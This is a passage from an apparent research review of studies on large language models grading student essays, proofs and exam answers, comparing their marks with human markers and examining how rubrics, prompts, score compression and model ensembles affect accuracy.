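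High agreement is also ambiguous, because a grader can match human marks for the wrong reasons. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues added five marked scripts to an essay prompt that already contained the marking guidance. The mean absolute error of the models' averaged marks fell from 12.9 to 3.2 points out of 100, below the 6.8 points by which human markers differed from each other. Yet the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero. The examples showed the models where marks usually fall but didn't help them identify the better essays.

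A grader may also reward features that usually accompany correct work. Yeadon and colleagues had the models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions without a reference answer, and the models' rankings agreed well with the human rankings. But on 13 of the questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the humans had given zero. These answers were numerical, with suitable units and a plausible format but the wrong value. Such cases barely affect the overall agreement as long as most well-presented answers are correct.

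Changing only the prompt gives better evidence of its effect, and Mathew and colleagues did this in a side test. When they added two marked essays to the prompt for the short stories, Llama 3's QWK rose from 0.19 to 0.46 and GPT-4.1's from 0.15 to 0.30. Llama 3's correlation with the human marks rose much less, from 0.49 to 0.57, so the examples seem mainly to have changed how it used the scale. Llama 4 did slightly worse on the undergraduate essays with examples than without. Still, some of the low agreement in the main comparison is due to the prompt used there.

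Hardy's paper includes two small wording experiments, but neither tests the wording of a rubric. In the first, Hardy asked ChatGPT in May 2024 to mark a child's story for spelling, grammar and punctuation on a scale of 0 to 2. ChatGPT gave the story a 1 when the prompt described the writer as a "White" student and a 0 when it described the writer as a "Black" student. Hardy ran each version only once, so random variation could explain the difference.

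The second experiment used an assistant from Khan Academy, an education non-profit, that drafts support plans for pupils with special educational needs. Adding up to two spaces before or after the text in a field produced a different plan, whereas resubmitting identical text returned the same one. The assistant was therefore sensitive to changes with no meaning, but it was writing plans rather than marking work.

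### Whether newer models do better

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Hardy | BERT and other encoders, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama, Mistral and others |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek Prover v2 |
| Mathew and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout |
| Levine and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash |
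| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 |
| Schaus and Ronval | Gemini 3.8 Flash and a smaller open-weights model |

Hardy's meta-analysis and the two main essay comparisons rely mostly on models that have since been replaced. Researchers have tested newer models on other work. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 on the Linux exam, and Corsi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology assignments.

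These studies do not clearly show whether newer models are better at marking essays. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next, and on the persuasive letters Llama 4 Scout agreed with the human graders less than Llama 2 did. Yeadon and colleagues used more recent models, but their human essay marks were too inconsistent to test whether those models were better. The models tested by Corsi and colleagues did better, and two of them reached a QWK of nearly 0.5 on the Cambridge assignments. However, those researchers also chose a prompt for each model after trying several, and they used different essays, so the improvement may not come from the models.

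## Close readings of disagreements over student intent and partial understanding

Several research teams have reexamined answers on which a model and a human grader disagreed, to see how each had read the student's work. In some cases, the model graded the literal text while the human credited what the student evidently meant. In others, the model credited an idea the student had never expressed.

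### Five linked parts of one proof

Mahinpei and colleagues chose a difficult question with five parts, A to E, that students work through in sequence. For each of the 30 submissions, one graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate teaching assistant and o3-mini independently chose a rubric level for every part. Two copies of o3-mini each made a choice, and a third copy selected the better one as the model's grade. The table gives the percentage of submissions on which two graders chose the same level for solution quality.

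| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| B | 100 | 73 | 73 |
| C | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| D | 70 | 67 | 47 |
| E | 93 | 33 | 33 |
| All parts | 87 | 67 | 63 |

Agreement with the model fell on later parts, but unevenly. On parts C and D the human graders often disagreed with each other too, and the graduates agreed with the model almost as often as with the undergraduates. Across all 150 pairs of marks, the graduates differed from the model 49 times and from the undergraduates 20 times. Part E accounts for 18 of the 29 extra disagreements with the model, so a different final part might have produced a much smaller gap.

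These percentages count only exact matches, so the evidence of which grader was harsher comes from reading the disputed submissions. When two human graders disagreed, one had often missed an error. The model, in its disagreements with humans, had often found a real mistake but graded the proof lower than the human did, probably because the rubric does not clearly separate major from minor errors.

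The model also required more explicit reasoning. A sample problem from the course shows how this can happen. It asks students to prove that completing a set of n cards by buying random cards one at a time takes, on average, a number of purchases proportional to n log n. Suppose a student shows that the expected number is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) and then states without proof that this grows like n log n. The rubric asks for "an appropriate level of detail", and a grader has to know the course to tell whether the last step can be taken as a known fact or needs a proof.

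A separate survey offers some support for this explanation. Thirteen other teaching assistants compared feedback from the model and from human graders without knowing its source. One rejected the model's feedback that more explanation was needed, commenting, "The steps are pretty clear."

Some students also lost marks for using unfamiliar strategies. Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest that human graders use discretion when an early mistake affects later parts. This could explain the result for part E, where a strict grader might penalise the same mistake again. But they do not report how many disagreements on part E involved an earlier error, or how often any of the four causes occurred.

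The published prompt has no rule for errors carried forward. A proof that reasons correctly from a false earlier result is not "fully correct", so a grader who applies the rubric literally has grounds to mark it down. A lack of context does not explain the gap, because the model could see each student's work on the earlier parts.

### Answers that depend on earlier answers

In the Linux exam, by contrast, the model received one question and one answer at a time. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues inspected individual responses and repeatedly found that models had deducted marks for file names or paths that differed from the reference solution, even though the student had correctly created those files in an earlier question. Suppose the reference solution calls a new folder "backup" and a student calls it "copies". A later command that puts a file into "copies" works, but it looks wrong to a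 grader given only that command.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues argue that instructors consider what a student was trying to do, and that current models lack this ability. They expect that showing a model the whole exam would only partly solve the problem, but they did not test this. A human who saw only the later command would probably deduct marks too, so these errors may be due only to missing information. The proof study gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because o3-mini disagreed with the graders most on the last part even though it could see the earlier ones. But o3-mini is an older model, and proofs are harder to interpret than file names.

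The prompt may also have encouraged literal marking. Both versions tell the model to penalise "syntax errors and omissions", and to give partial credit only when an answer shows understanding "despite minor errors". The study did not include a prompt without these instructions, so it cannot show how many deductions they caused.

It does show how agreement changed when the researchers added the rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as two sets of marks rank and space the answers more similarly. The version they used for the models is not lowered when one grader is harsher than another by a constant amount. Each cell below gives agreement without the rubric, then with it.

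| Model | Read-only commands | Basic file changes | Permissions and pipelines | Advanced management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.88 |
| GLM 5 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.87 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.82 |

Over the whole exam, the rubric raised the models' agreement with the instructors from 0.78–0.83 to 0.84–0.89, depending on the model. The instructors agreed with each other at 0.95, on a slightly different version of the measure. The models also graded less severely with the rubric. Their average exam marks rose from 4.6–5.0 to 5.0–5.4 out of 10, compared with the instructors' average of 5.4. Some of the models' severity under the minimal prompt therefore came from the lack of a rubric.

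The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the fuller prompt also tells the model to compare the student's answer with the correct solution. The paper is inconsistent about whether the minimal prompt also included this reference answer. The text describes it as an addition in the fuller prompt, but the printed template for the minimal prompt already has a place for it. If only the fuller prompt contained the reference answer, its inclusion may explain part of the improvement.

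Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that agreement falls consistently as questions become more complex, and they recommend human review for the two hardest groups, but their figures do not show a steady fall. Without the rubric, three of the four models had their lowest agreement on basic file changes, the second-easiest group. With the rubric, Gemini's agreement was nearly the same on all four groups.

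All four models gained most from the rubric on basic file changes. These questions ask students to create, copy or rename files, so acceptable answers may differ in their names and paths. The rubric may have helped here by listing alternative solutions, but this is only a guess because the researchers did not count file-name errors by question type.

Models can also give too much credit for work that follows a mistake. Human graders often credit such work too, as in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where teaching assistants on a large university exam usually gave full credit for later steps that applied the right method to a wrong earlier value. But in one case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student simplified a function incorrectly, and an expert gave the solution 2 marks out of 14 under a rubric that treated the mistake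 as invalidating the rest of the proof. A Gemini model identified the mistake but still credited the later work on the wrong function, giving a mark 9 points higher than the expert's.

In a similar physics example from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated an incorrect substitution as a minor numerical error and awarded 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the substitution invalidated the calculations that followed. A prompt that only tells the model to carry errors forward could therefore inflate some marks. The prompt also needs to specify which errors rule out further credit.

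### Typing errors and other small slips

It can also be unclear what a student meant when an answer contains a small slip. In *A Preliminary Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Grading Debugging Problems*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five chatbots grade about 60 students from two Python courses on finding and repairing bugs in a program. The rubric gave one point for identifying each bug and one for fixing it, and took off half a point for a "fix" that broke working code.

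The chatbots usually gave slightly lower marks than the instructor, though the two sets of marks correlated at 0.94 or higher. Pang and colleagues report that the chatbots often penalised typing errors or minor syntax errors that an instructor might overlook because the student's intent was clear. The published rubric does not specify whether a repair with a typing error counts as a fix. It isn't clear that such an error should be overlooked, since a missing colon stops a Python program from running and could itself be one of the bugs.

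This is weak evidence about how instructors in general would treat such errors, because one lead instructor supplied all the human marks and the paper gives no count of the deductions for typing errors. Another instructor might have made some of the same deductions.

In the Linux exam, the models also took marks off answers that the instructors considered perfect. Even with the rubric, they gave full marks to between 367 and 452 answers, compared with the instructors' 557. GPT-5.2 also gave fewer zeros than the instructors (213 compared with 350), so it was too harsh on some good answers and too generous to some poor ones. An instruction to be more lenient might reduce the harshness, but would probably make the excess generosity worse.

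### Reading in too much

A model can also supply an idea that is missing from the student's answer. In *SteLLA*, Qiu, White and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 grade 175 answers from a college biology exam. The students had to rank three molecules by how strongly they repel or attract water and explain the ranking. The researchers turned each of the four rubric points into a separate question, which GPT-4 scored as 0 or 1.

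One of these questions was whether molecule 1 is entirely non-polar, which means roughly that its electric charge is evenly spread. A student wrote that molecule 1 "does not have donor or acceptor", referring to the parts of molecules that form hydrogen bonds. GPT-4 took this to suggest that the molecule was non-polar and awarded the point. The human graders withheld it because the instructor wanted to test the concept of non-polarity, which the student had not mentioned. Qiu and colleagues accept that GPT-4's inference might be true in general, but the student may not have made it.

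GPT-4 could also be too literal. Another student explained that molecule 2 has an OH group and can therefore form hydrogen bonds. The rubric's example was molecule 3, but the human graders gave both relevant points because the student understood the concept. GPT-4 gave neither because the questions it was given were specifically about molecule 3. The instructor and the graders later agreed that GPT-4 had followed its instructions correctly. The researchers had lost the underlying idea when they turned the rubric into questions.

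The amount GPT-4 inferred from students' answers varied even on a single rubric point. It denied the non-polarity point to a student who had called molecule 1 hydrophobic "because it is a carbon chain", and this time the human graders did too. Describing GPT-4 as a lenient or a strict grader would therefore leave out much of what went wrong.

Graders can over-read proofs too. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a student defined a graph incorrectly and then applied a theorem that made no sense for that graph. One justification for a mark of 6 relied on the assumption that the student had implicitly corrected the definition partway through, although nothing in the proof supports this. Another, for a mark of 0, traced the consequences of the error. In a case from *RealMath-Eval*, a model treated a fragment as a complete alternative method, while the expert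 gave the whole solution 1 mark out of 14.

Help from the examiner can also make a student's understanding look better than it is. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams in which one model talks to the student and another assigns the grade. The grading model appears to have awarded the top grade too readily because it gave too much credit for ideas that detailed follow-up questions had drawn out. Updating the grade after each turn seems to have caused this, since the same model gave different grades when it read the whole transcript afresh.

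Models may over-read some answers because they overlook signs of misunderstanding. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that, in a software engineering course, models identified student misconceptions much less often than instructors did. That finding concerns written feedback, so it does not directly show how many marks the models gave in error.

### What changes to the prompt achieved

A close reading can suggest a rule that the prompt lacks, but the only way to find out whether the rule helps is to add it and grade the same work again.

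Before the main study, Mahinpei and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on four other problems. The simplest contained the problem, the rubric and the student's answer. The others added a graded example, the instructor's solution, or a request to explain the reasoning. The table shows how often o3-mini and the human grader chose the same level for solution quality on the longer problems.

| Prompt | Submissions without mistakes | Submissions with mistakes |
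|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 48% | 21% |
| With a graded example | 5% | 21% |
| With the instructor's solution | 52% | 26% |
| With a request for reasoning | 33% | 21% |

The samples were small and the margins of error wide, so the differences between 21 and 26 per cent mean little. None of the additions helped much on submissions with mistakes, where partial credit matters most. Even when the human found no mistakes, the best prompt matched the human's level only about half the time. But none of the four prompts was designed to test a rule about skipped steps, earlier errors or the boundary between major and minor mistakes, so the comparison does not show whether such rules would help.

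Qiu and colleagues tried to prevent over-reading by telling GPT-4 to act as a biology instructor and to base its grade only on the question, the full-credit answer and the student's answer. They found it hard to eliminate the errors this way, but give no figures. A rule for the particular question might work better than these general instructions, such as one requiring the student to mention non-polarity or describe it in other words. But one of their question-specific rules encourages inference by accepting an answer that "mentions or implies" that a molecule contains just carbon.

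Changing a prompt's wording can move marks closer to human ones, as *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) found with a more liberal partial-credit policy. But the average mark could move closer to the human average even if the model makes new errors on answers it previously graded correctly. A fair test of any new rule needs to include those answers as well as the disputed ones.

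### Human graders disagree about intent too

Human graders, whose marks have so far served as the standard, also differ over how much understanding to infer from an answer. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) asked 29 chemistry instructors to grade real exam answers chosen because they seemed partly correct. Three of the 12 answers received marks ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Among the more experienced instructors, those who inferred understanding beyond the written words gave marks about 11 percentage points higher than those who read literally, after adjustment for other differences.

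The instructors had to devise their own rubrics, so a shared one might have reduced the variation. But they also disagreed on principle, and instructors on both sides appealed to fairness. One was almost certain that a student could have explained the answer if asked, but added, "I don't have evidence". Herridge and colleagues classed three of the 29 instructors as switching between the two approaches.

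Mathematicians showed similar disagreement in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), where four of them scored seven student proofs on a 10-point scale. Their scores for at least four of the proofs varied by 3 points or more, partly because they had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led to it. A detailed rubric and shared conventions may therefore have contributed a lot to the much closer agreement among the teaching assistants in the proof course.

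A generous reading can be unfair to students who show their work. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, gave 30 physics instructors two solutions with the same correct final answer. One included detailed reasoning that revealed two mistakes that cancelled out, and the other had almost no explanation. Thirteen instructors marked the sparse solution higher, 12 marked the detailed one higher, and five scored them equally.

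Henderson and colleagues explain this by where instructors place the burden of proof. Some instructors award points only when a student demonstrates understanding. Others deduct points only when they can see a definite mistake, which favours students who write too little to reveal one. Five of the six instructors whose interviews they analysed in detail took the second approach. Most of the teaching assistants in *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016) also preferred the bare solution.

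A grader's beliefs about the author can also affect the evaluation. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians arguments attributed to either colleagues or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. If graders fill gaps more readily for people they expect to be competent, crediting intent could favour students with a good reputation. A model that knows nothing about the student avoids this particular bias.

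When human graders disagree, a model may consistently take one side. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions using the same materials (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 2026). In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without naming the section of law that decided the case. The official grading rules allow at most 1 mark out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not cover missing citations.

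One examiner scored these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners scored each of them between 6 and 8. Twenty-two of the models averaged at least 5, which put them closer to the lenient majority, and no model consistently matched the strict examiner. The three models that the researchers studied most closely all named the missing section in their explanations, but deducted only some marks for it rather than nearly all of them.

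Three answers to one question are too few to show that models generally favour lenient readings, and in the proof course o3-mini was usually the stricter grader. But the case shows a problem with choosing a model or prompt by its average agreement with human graders. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this method favours the majority's reading, even when the rubric supports the minority's equally well. A course team would do better to decide first whether an unclear answer gets the benefit of the doubt, then give students, human graders and the model the same rule.

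## A factorial experiment on marking prompts at three universities

Most studies described so far used one prompt, or compared prompts that differed in several ways at once. Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts from interchangeable parts and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same psychology assignments with each one. This makes it possible to trace a change in the marks to a particular part of the prompt.

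### The assignments and the 27 prompts

The 761 assignments came from 125 student volunteers, according to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the research team's own summary from May 2026. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, Manchester Metropolitan (Manchester Met) 456 pieces of coursework, and Nottingham 172 assignments of several kinds.

The researchers first drew about a fifth of each university's assignments at random, 153 in total, as a calibration set. They compared all 27 prompts on this set and chose one for each model. The other 608 assignments formed the held-out set, which they used only to measure accuracy. They kept the sets separate because the best of 27 prompts on any sample does well partly by luck, so its accuracy on that sample overestimates its accuracy on other assignments.

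Three parts of the prompt varied, and each had three versions:

- Rubric: none, condensed or full.
- Distribution of earlier marks: not given, given, or given with a warning against bunching marks in the middle of the scale.
- Scoring strategy: give a mark directly, assess each criterion first, or choose a degree class first.

The experiment used a factorial design, combining three versions of each of three prompt parts to give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts. Each version had one fixed text, and the parts always came in the same order. Nine prompts had the full rubric and nine had no rubric. Both groups included every combination of the other two parts, so the difference in average error between them is due to the rubric. Researchers can also use the design to test whether the rubric's effect depends on the scoring strategy, which they could not do by adding one part after another.

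### What each part of the prompt did

The main measure of error was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between machine and human marks. It counts large misses more heavily than the MAE does. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, a spread of 3.3. Claude's spread was 1.2 points and GPT's was 0.7. A degree class is usually ten points wide, so the choice of prompt could change Gemini's typical error by a third of a class but made little difference to GPT's.

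The table averages the published RMSE figures over the nine prompts that share each version.

| Part of the prompt | Version | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | None | 10.97 | 9.36 | 9.14 |
| | Condensed | 11.02 | 9.50 | 9.03 |
| | Full | 10.89 | 10.89 | 9.10 |
| Distribution of marks | Not given | 11.17 | 10.17 | 9.16 |
| | Given | 10.77 | 9.56 | 9.03 |
| | Given, with warning | 10.95 | 10.02 | 9.07 |
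| Scoring strategy | Direct | 10.94 | 10.20 | 9.24 |
| | Criterion by criterion | 11.19 | 9.63 | 8.96 |
| | Degree class first | 10.76 | 9.91 | 9.07 |

The full rubric did not reliably help any model. It raised Gemini's MAE by 1.26 points compared with no rubric, and changed the other two models' MAE by 0.06 or less. It raised Gemini's average RMSE by 2.4 points when Gemini marked directly, but by only 0.9 when Gemini chose a degree class first.

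Rubrics can still help, as they did on the Linux exam and in some later experiments. The Linux rubric, which improved agreement, listed particular errors and deductions, whereas the full rubric here was each university's published description of its degree classes, which has to cover every essay in the subject. The result also does not show that Gemini misread the criteria, since the human markers may not have followed them closely.

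Stating the distribution of marks in the prompt reduced the MAE by about half a point for Claude and Gemini. For GPT, it did not improve accuracy and lowered the marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 points on average. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers calculated the distributions from the same assignments they used to test the prompts.

The warning about mid-range marks did not improve any model. It raised Claude's MAE by 0.21 points and further lowered Claude's and GPT's marks. One plausible reason is that the warning encourages more extreme marks without giving the model any new way to tell which essays deserve them.

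Scoring strategy had a clear effect only for Claude, which did best when it chose a degree class first. The choice of model accounted for more of the variation in error than any single part of the prompt.

### Why an earlier analysis found a different result for GPT

The same team had already analysed the calibration set for a poster at the 2026 Educational Data Mining conference (EDM). *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, reported that scoring strategy had a significant effect on GPT and explained 35 per cent of the variance in its error between prompts. In the full paper, published in October, however, no part of the prompt reliably affected GPT.

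The two analyses answer different questions. For the poster, the researchers calculated each prompt's RMSE over the whole calibration set and compared the 27 values for each model. The 35 per cent is a share of the differences between GPT's prompts, which were small. GPT's three strategies are at most 0.28 points apart in the table above. Using one value per prompt also discards the variation between assignments, so the test cannot show whether the pattern would hold for other essays.

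The October analysis treated each assignment as a separate case and tested whether changing the strategy affected GPT's error consistently across assignments. The p-value was 0.03, or 0.16 after correcting for testing nine effects at once. This analysis is the better guide to how a prompt will perform on new work. Strategy may have a small effect on GPT's error, but the evidence is too weak to be a good reason for choosing one prompt over another.

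The poster also reports gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 points between the best and worst results at each university. These gaps reflect differences between models as well as prompts. At Cambridge, for instance, the best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude. The gaps therefore overstate what someone could gain by rewording the prompt for a model they already use.

### Whether a good prompt carries over

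Each model had a different best prompt on the calibration set. Claude's omitted the rubric, included the distribution of marks, and had the model choose a degree class first. Gemini's was the same except that it had the model assess each criterion first. GPT's combined the condensed rubric, the distribution, the warning and criterion-by-criterion scoring.

GPT's RMSE was 8.78 with Claude's best prompt and 8.76 with its own. Gemini's RMSE was 0.7 points higher with Claude's prompt than with its own, and Claude's was about one point higher with GPT's. In the full analysis, the effects of both the rubric and the strategy varied reliably between models, which supports the conclusion that prompts affect models differently. But the fact that each model had a different best prompt is not strong evidence on its own, because several prompts were nearly tied.

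The evidence that prompts transfer between universities is much weaker. For each model, Corsi and colleagues ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university. The top-ranked prompt matched the one chosen on the pooled data in only two of the nine combinations of model and university. The prompt chosen for Gemini on the pooled data had no rubric and ranked 18th at Cambridge, where Gemini's best prompt included the full rubric. The rank correlations between universities ranged from −0.61 to 0.53 and centred near zero.

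This pattern could arise because different prompts suit different universities, or it could arise by chance. The rankings for each university are based on 27 assignments at Cambridge, 32 at Nottingham and 87 at Manchester Met, and many prompts differ by a few tenths of a point. In the poster's analysis, the best result at Manchester Met came from GPT with the full rubric. The October analysis left out five of the university's 92 calibration assignments because some marks were missing, and in that analysis GPT's best prompt there had no rubric. A course team that tried 27 prompts on 30 marked essays would therefore have little reason to trust the prompt that scored best.

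For this reason, the researchers used the pooled data to choose the final prompts, but 60 per cent of that data came from Manchester Met. These prompts ranked between first and fourth there, but as low as 18th at Cambridge and 14th at Nottingham.

### Accuracy on the held-out assignments

Each model then marked the held-out assignments with its selected prompt. Their QWK with the human marks varied widely between universities.

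| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best QWK, single model | 0.609 (GPT) | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.334 (Claude) |
| Best QWK, models combined | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| RMSE of the three models | 7.3–8.2 | 6.7–7.6 | 10.6–10.9 |
| Standard deviation of human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The last row gives the standard deviation of the human marks, which equals the RMSE of a grader that gave every assignment its university's average mark. The models did clearly better than this at Cambridge and only slightly better at Manchester Met, while at Nottingham Claude and GPT did worse. The models still ranked the essays better than chance at all three universities, and part of their error came from marking too low on average. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks fell within the published range for pairs of human markers only at Cambridge.

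The October data do not support the explanation in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a University of Cambridge news article about the project published in May. The article attributed the gap between universities to the range of grades, which it described as narrowest at Cambridge. Nottingham had the narrowest range in the October data. The MAEs at Cambridge and Manchester Met differed by 3.1 points, and Corsi and colleagues estimated that giving both universities the same mix of degree classes would remove only 12 per cent of the difference. Among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

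The remaining gap has several possible causes. All the Cambridge work came from exams and all the Manchester Met work was coursework, so a difference between universities could be a difference between kinds of assignment. Within Manchester Met, the models under-marked research and laboratory reports by 6.0 points on average and essays by only 1.4. The human marks may also have been less consistent at one university than another, but this can't be checked because each assignment had only one human mark.

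### Score compression

All three models compressed their marks at every university. Machine marks were 11.6 points too high on average for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for Firsts. Machine marks were most accurate for work that humans had marked in the low 60s. When two assignments differed by 10 points in their human marks, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average.

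Part of this shrinkage would occur with any second grader, as with the school essays. The slope $b$ of a line that predicts machine marks from human marks is

$$b = r \times \frac{s_m}{s_h}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of marks and $s_m$ and $s_h$ are their standard deviations. For the three models combined, the correlation was roughly 0.47. Even if their marks had been as spread out as the human marks, a 10-point human difference would have become about 4.7 points. The narrower spread of the machine marks accounts for the rest of the shrinkage, to 2.7 points.

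Corsi and colleagues tried to correct Claude's marks in two steps. They first added a constant 3.9 points, an amount estimated on the calibration set. On the held-out set, this raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered MAE from 7.4 to 6.7. When they also stretched the marks away from the average to match the human spread, QWK rose to 0.49, but MAE went back up to 7.6.

Stretching the marks increases the error because it enlarges the mistakes along with the real differences between essays. When a grader's marks correlate with human marks at 0.47, the spread that gives the smallest squared error is only 0.47 times the human spread. A grader that cannot reliably pick out the best essays therefore has a smaller squared error if its marks stay near the middle. Rescaling cannot make its marks both well spread and accurate, because that requires a grader that distinguishes better between essays.

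Other models and tasks show the same pattern. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. Their statistical model predicted machine marks about 16 points above the human mark for an essay with a human mark of 50, and 13 points below it for one with 80. They chose essays to cover the mark range, which makes this shrinkage toward the middle easier to see but also includes more essays whose single human mark may have been unusually high or low. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), GPT-5 avoided both ends of the scale when scoring drawings for clinical purposes.

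### Why averaging the models did not help

Averaging several graders works when their errors differ, because one grader's harsh mark offsets another's generous one. Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the three models, including a plain average and one weighted toward the more accurate models. The weighted average did not beat the best single model at any university by more than chance could explain. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which model will do best.

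The models' errors were too similar to cancel. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected from independent errors, and the errors of any two models correlated at 0.90 or more. If $k$ graders have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors correlates at $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{average}} = \sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

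Averaging three graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the typical error by only about 3 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent. The RMSE was between 9.5 and 9.6 for the single models and 9.3 for their average, which is close to the predicted reduction.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right. The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, the university where they agreed least with the human markers. Panels of models have the same weakness in other judging tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models provided about as much as 3.5 independent judges.

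Some of these shared errors may be the human markers' mistakes. If a tired marker gives a good essay 55 and all three models give it 65, the study counts this as an error that the models share, although they may be right. The correlation between the models' errors was still 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for the human mark, but models that had all recognised the same real quality would also agree in this way. A second, independent human mark on each assignment would help to separate the two explanations.

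### What the marks depended on

The researchers also looked for features of the writing that might explain the models' marks. They measured 33 features of each held-out assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence length, and combined them into six broader dimensions because many overlap. A linear regression on the six dimensions and the university explained 38.5 per cent of the variance in the models' combined marks but only 11.1 per cent of the variance in the human marks.

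The gap probably exaggerates how much more the models depended on language. Averaging three models makes their marks more predictable by removing some of their individual variation, although the figure for each model alone was still 32 to 37 per cent. Human marks also contain random error, which no feature of an essay can predict. If only half of the variance in the human marks reflected real differences between assignments, the regression would explain about 22 per cent of that half, still well below the models' figure. The regression also includes the university as a predictor, and every selected prompt gave the models the university's name and its distribution of marks.

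Length and vocabulary predicted both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity predicted the marks of all three models but had almost no relationship with the human marks. The association was small. An assignment one standard deviation above average in complexity received roughly 0.9 points more from the combined models. The regression cannot show that complex sentences caused the higher marks, since they may accompany other qualities that raise the models' marks.

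None of the selected prompts included the full rubric, so this analysis does not show whether including it would have made the models depend less on style. The analysis also does little to settle whether human graders tolerate small language errors more than models do, a question Mathew and colleagues left open. Human marks correlated with the number of spelling and grammar errors, but these were raw counts, which tend to be higher in longer essays.

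Whether a model gives too much weight to length depends partly on the human markers it is compared with. OpRaise describes the models as oversensitive to length and other features of language. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found the reverse for length when 18 open-weight models marked 1,000 essays by American school pupils. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores.

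### Other wordings, marked examples and newer models

Each version of each part had one wording, so the results apply only to those wordings. The finding about mid-range marks, for example, comes from a single three-sentence warning, and a more specific instruction might work better. The 125 volunteers contributed about six assignments each, and work by the same student is likely to be similar, so the results are probably less certain than they would be with 761 different students.

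Corsi and colleagues gave the models no marked example scripts, to test how they mark without local training. Other studies have found mixed results from supplying examples. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, and found only modest and inconsistent improvements. In *MADRAG* (2026), by contrast, supplying marked essays improved agreement on very high and very low scores, while having several models debate the score helped much less.

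No one appears to have published a rerun of the 27-prompt experiment on newer models. Outside researchers cannot easily attempt one because the students' consent does not allow the team to release the assignments. The closest evidence comes from Rangel and Davalos, who used a single prompt containing the official rubric. All 18 of their open-weight models compressed the scores, and combining the best ones did not improve on the best single model, which reached a QWK of 0.60. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, which is about how well human graders agree with each other on these essays. However, it marked only 50 of them, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

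Rangel and Davalos conclude that poor calibration to the human scale limits the models more than a lack of capacity does. They used 100 human-scored essays to adjust the scores from the three best models, taking each essay's length into account, and agreement rose to 0.76. Agreement was 0.62 when the adjustment left out length, and 0.69 when it used length alone, without a language model. Much of the improvement therefore came from copying the human graders' preference for longer essays, which the rubric may not justify.

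## Experiments on instructions about strictness and partial credit

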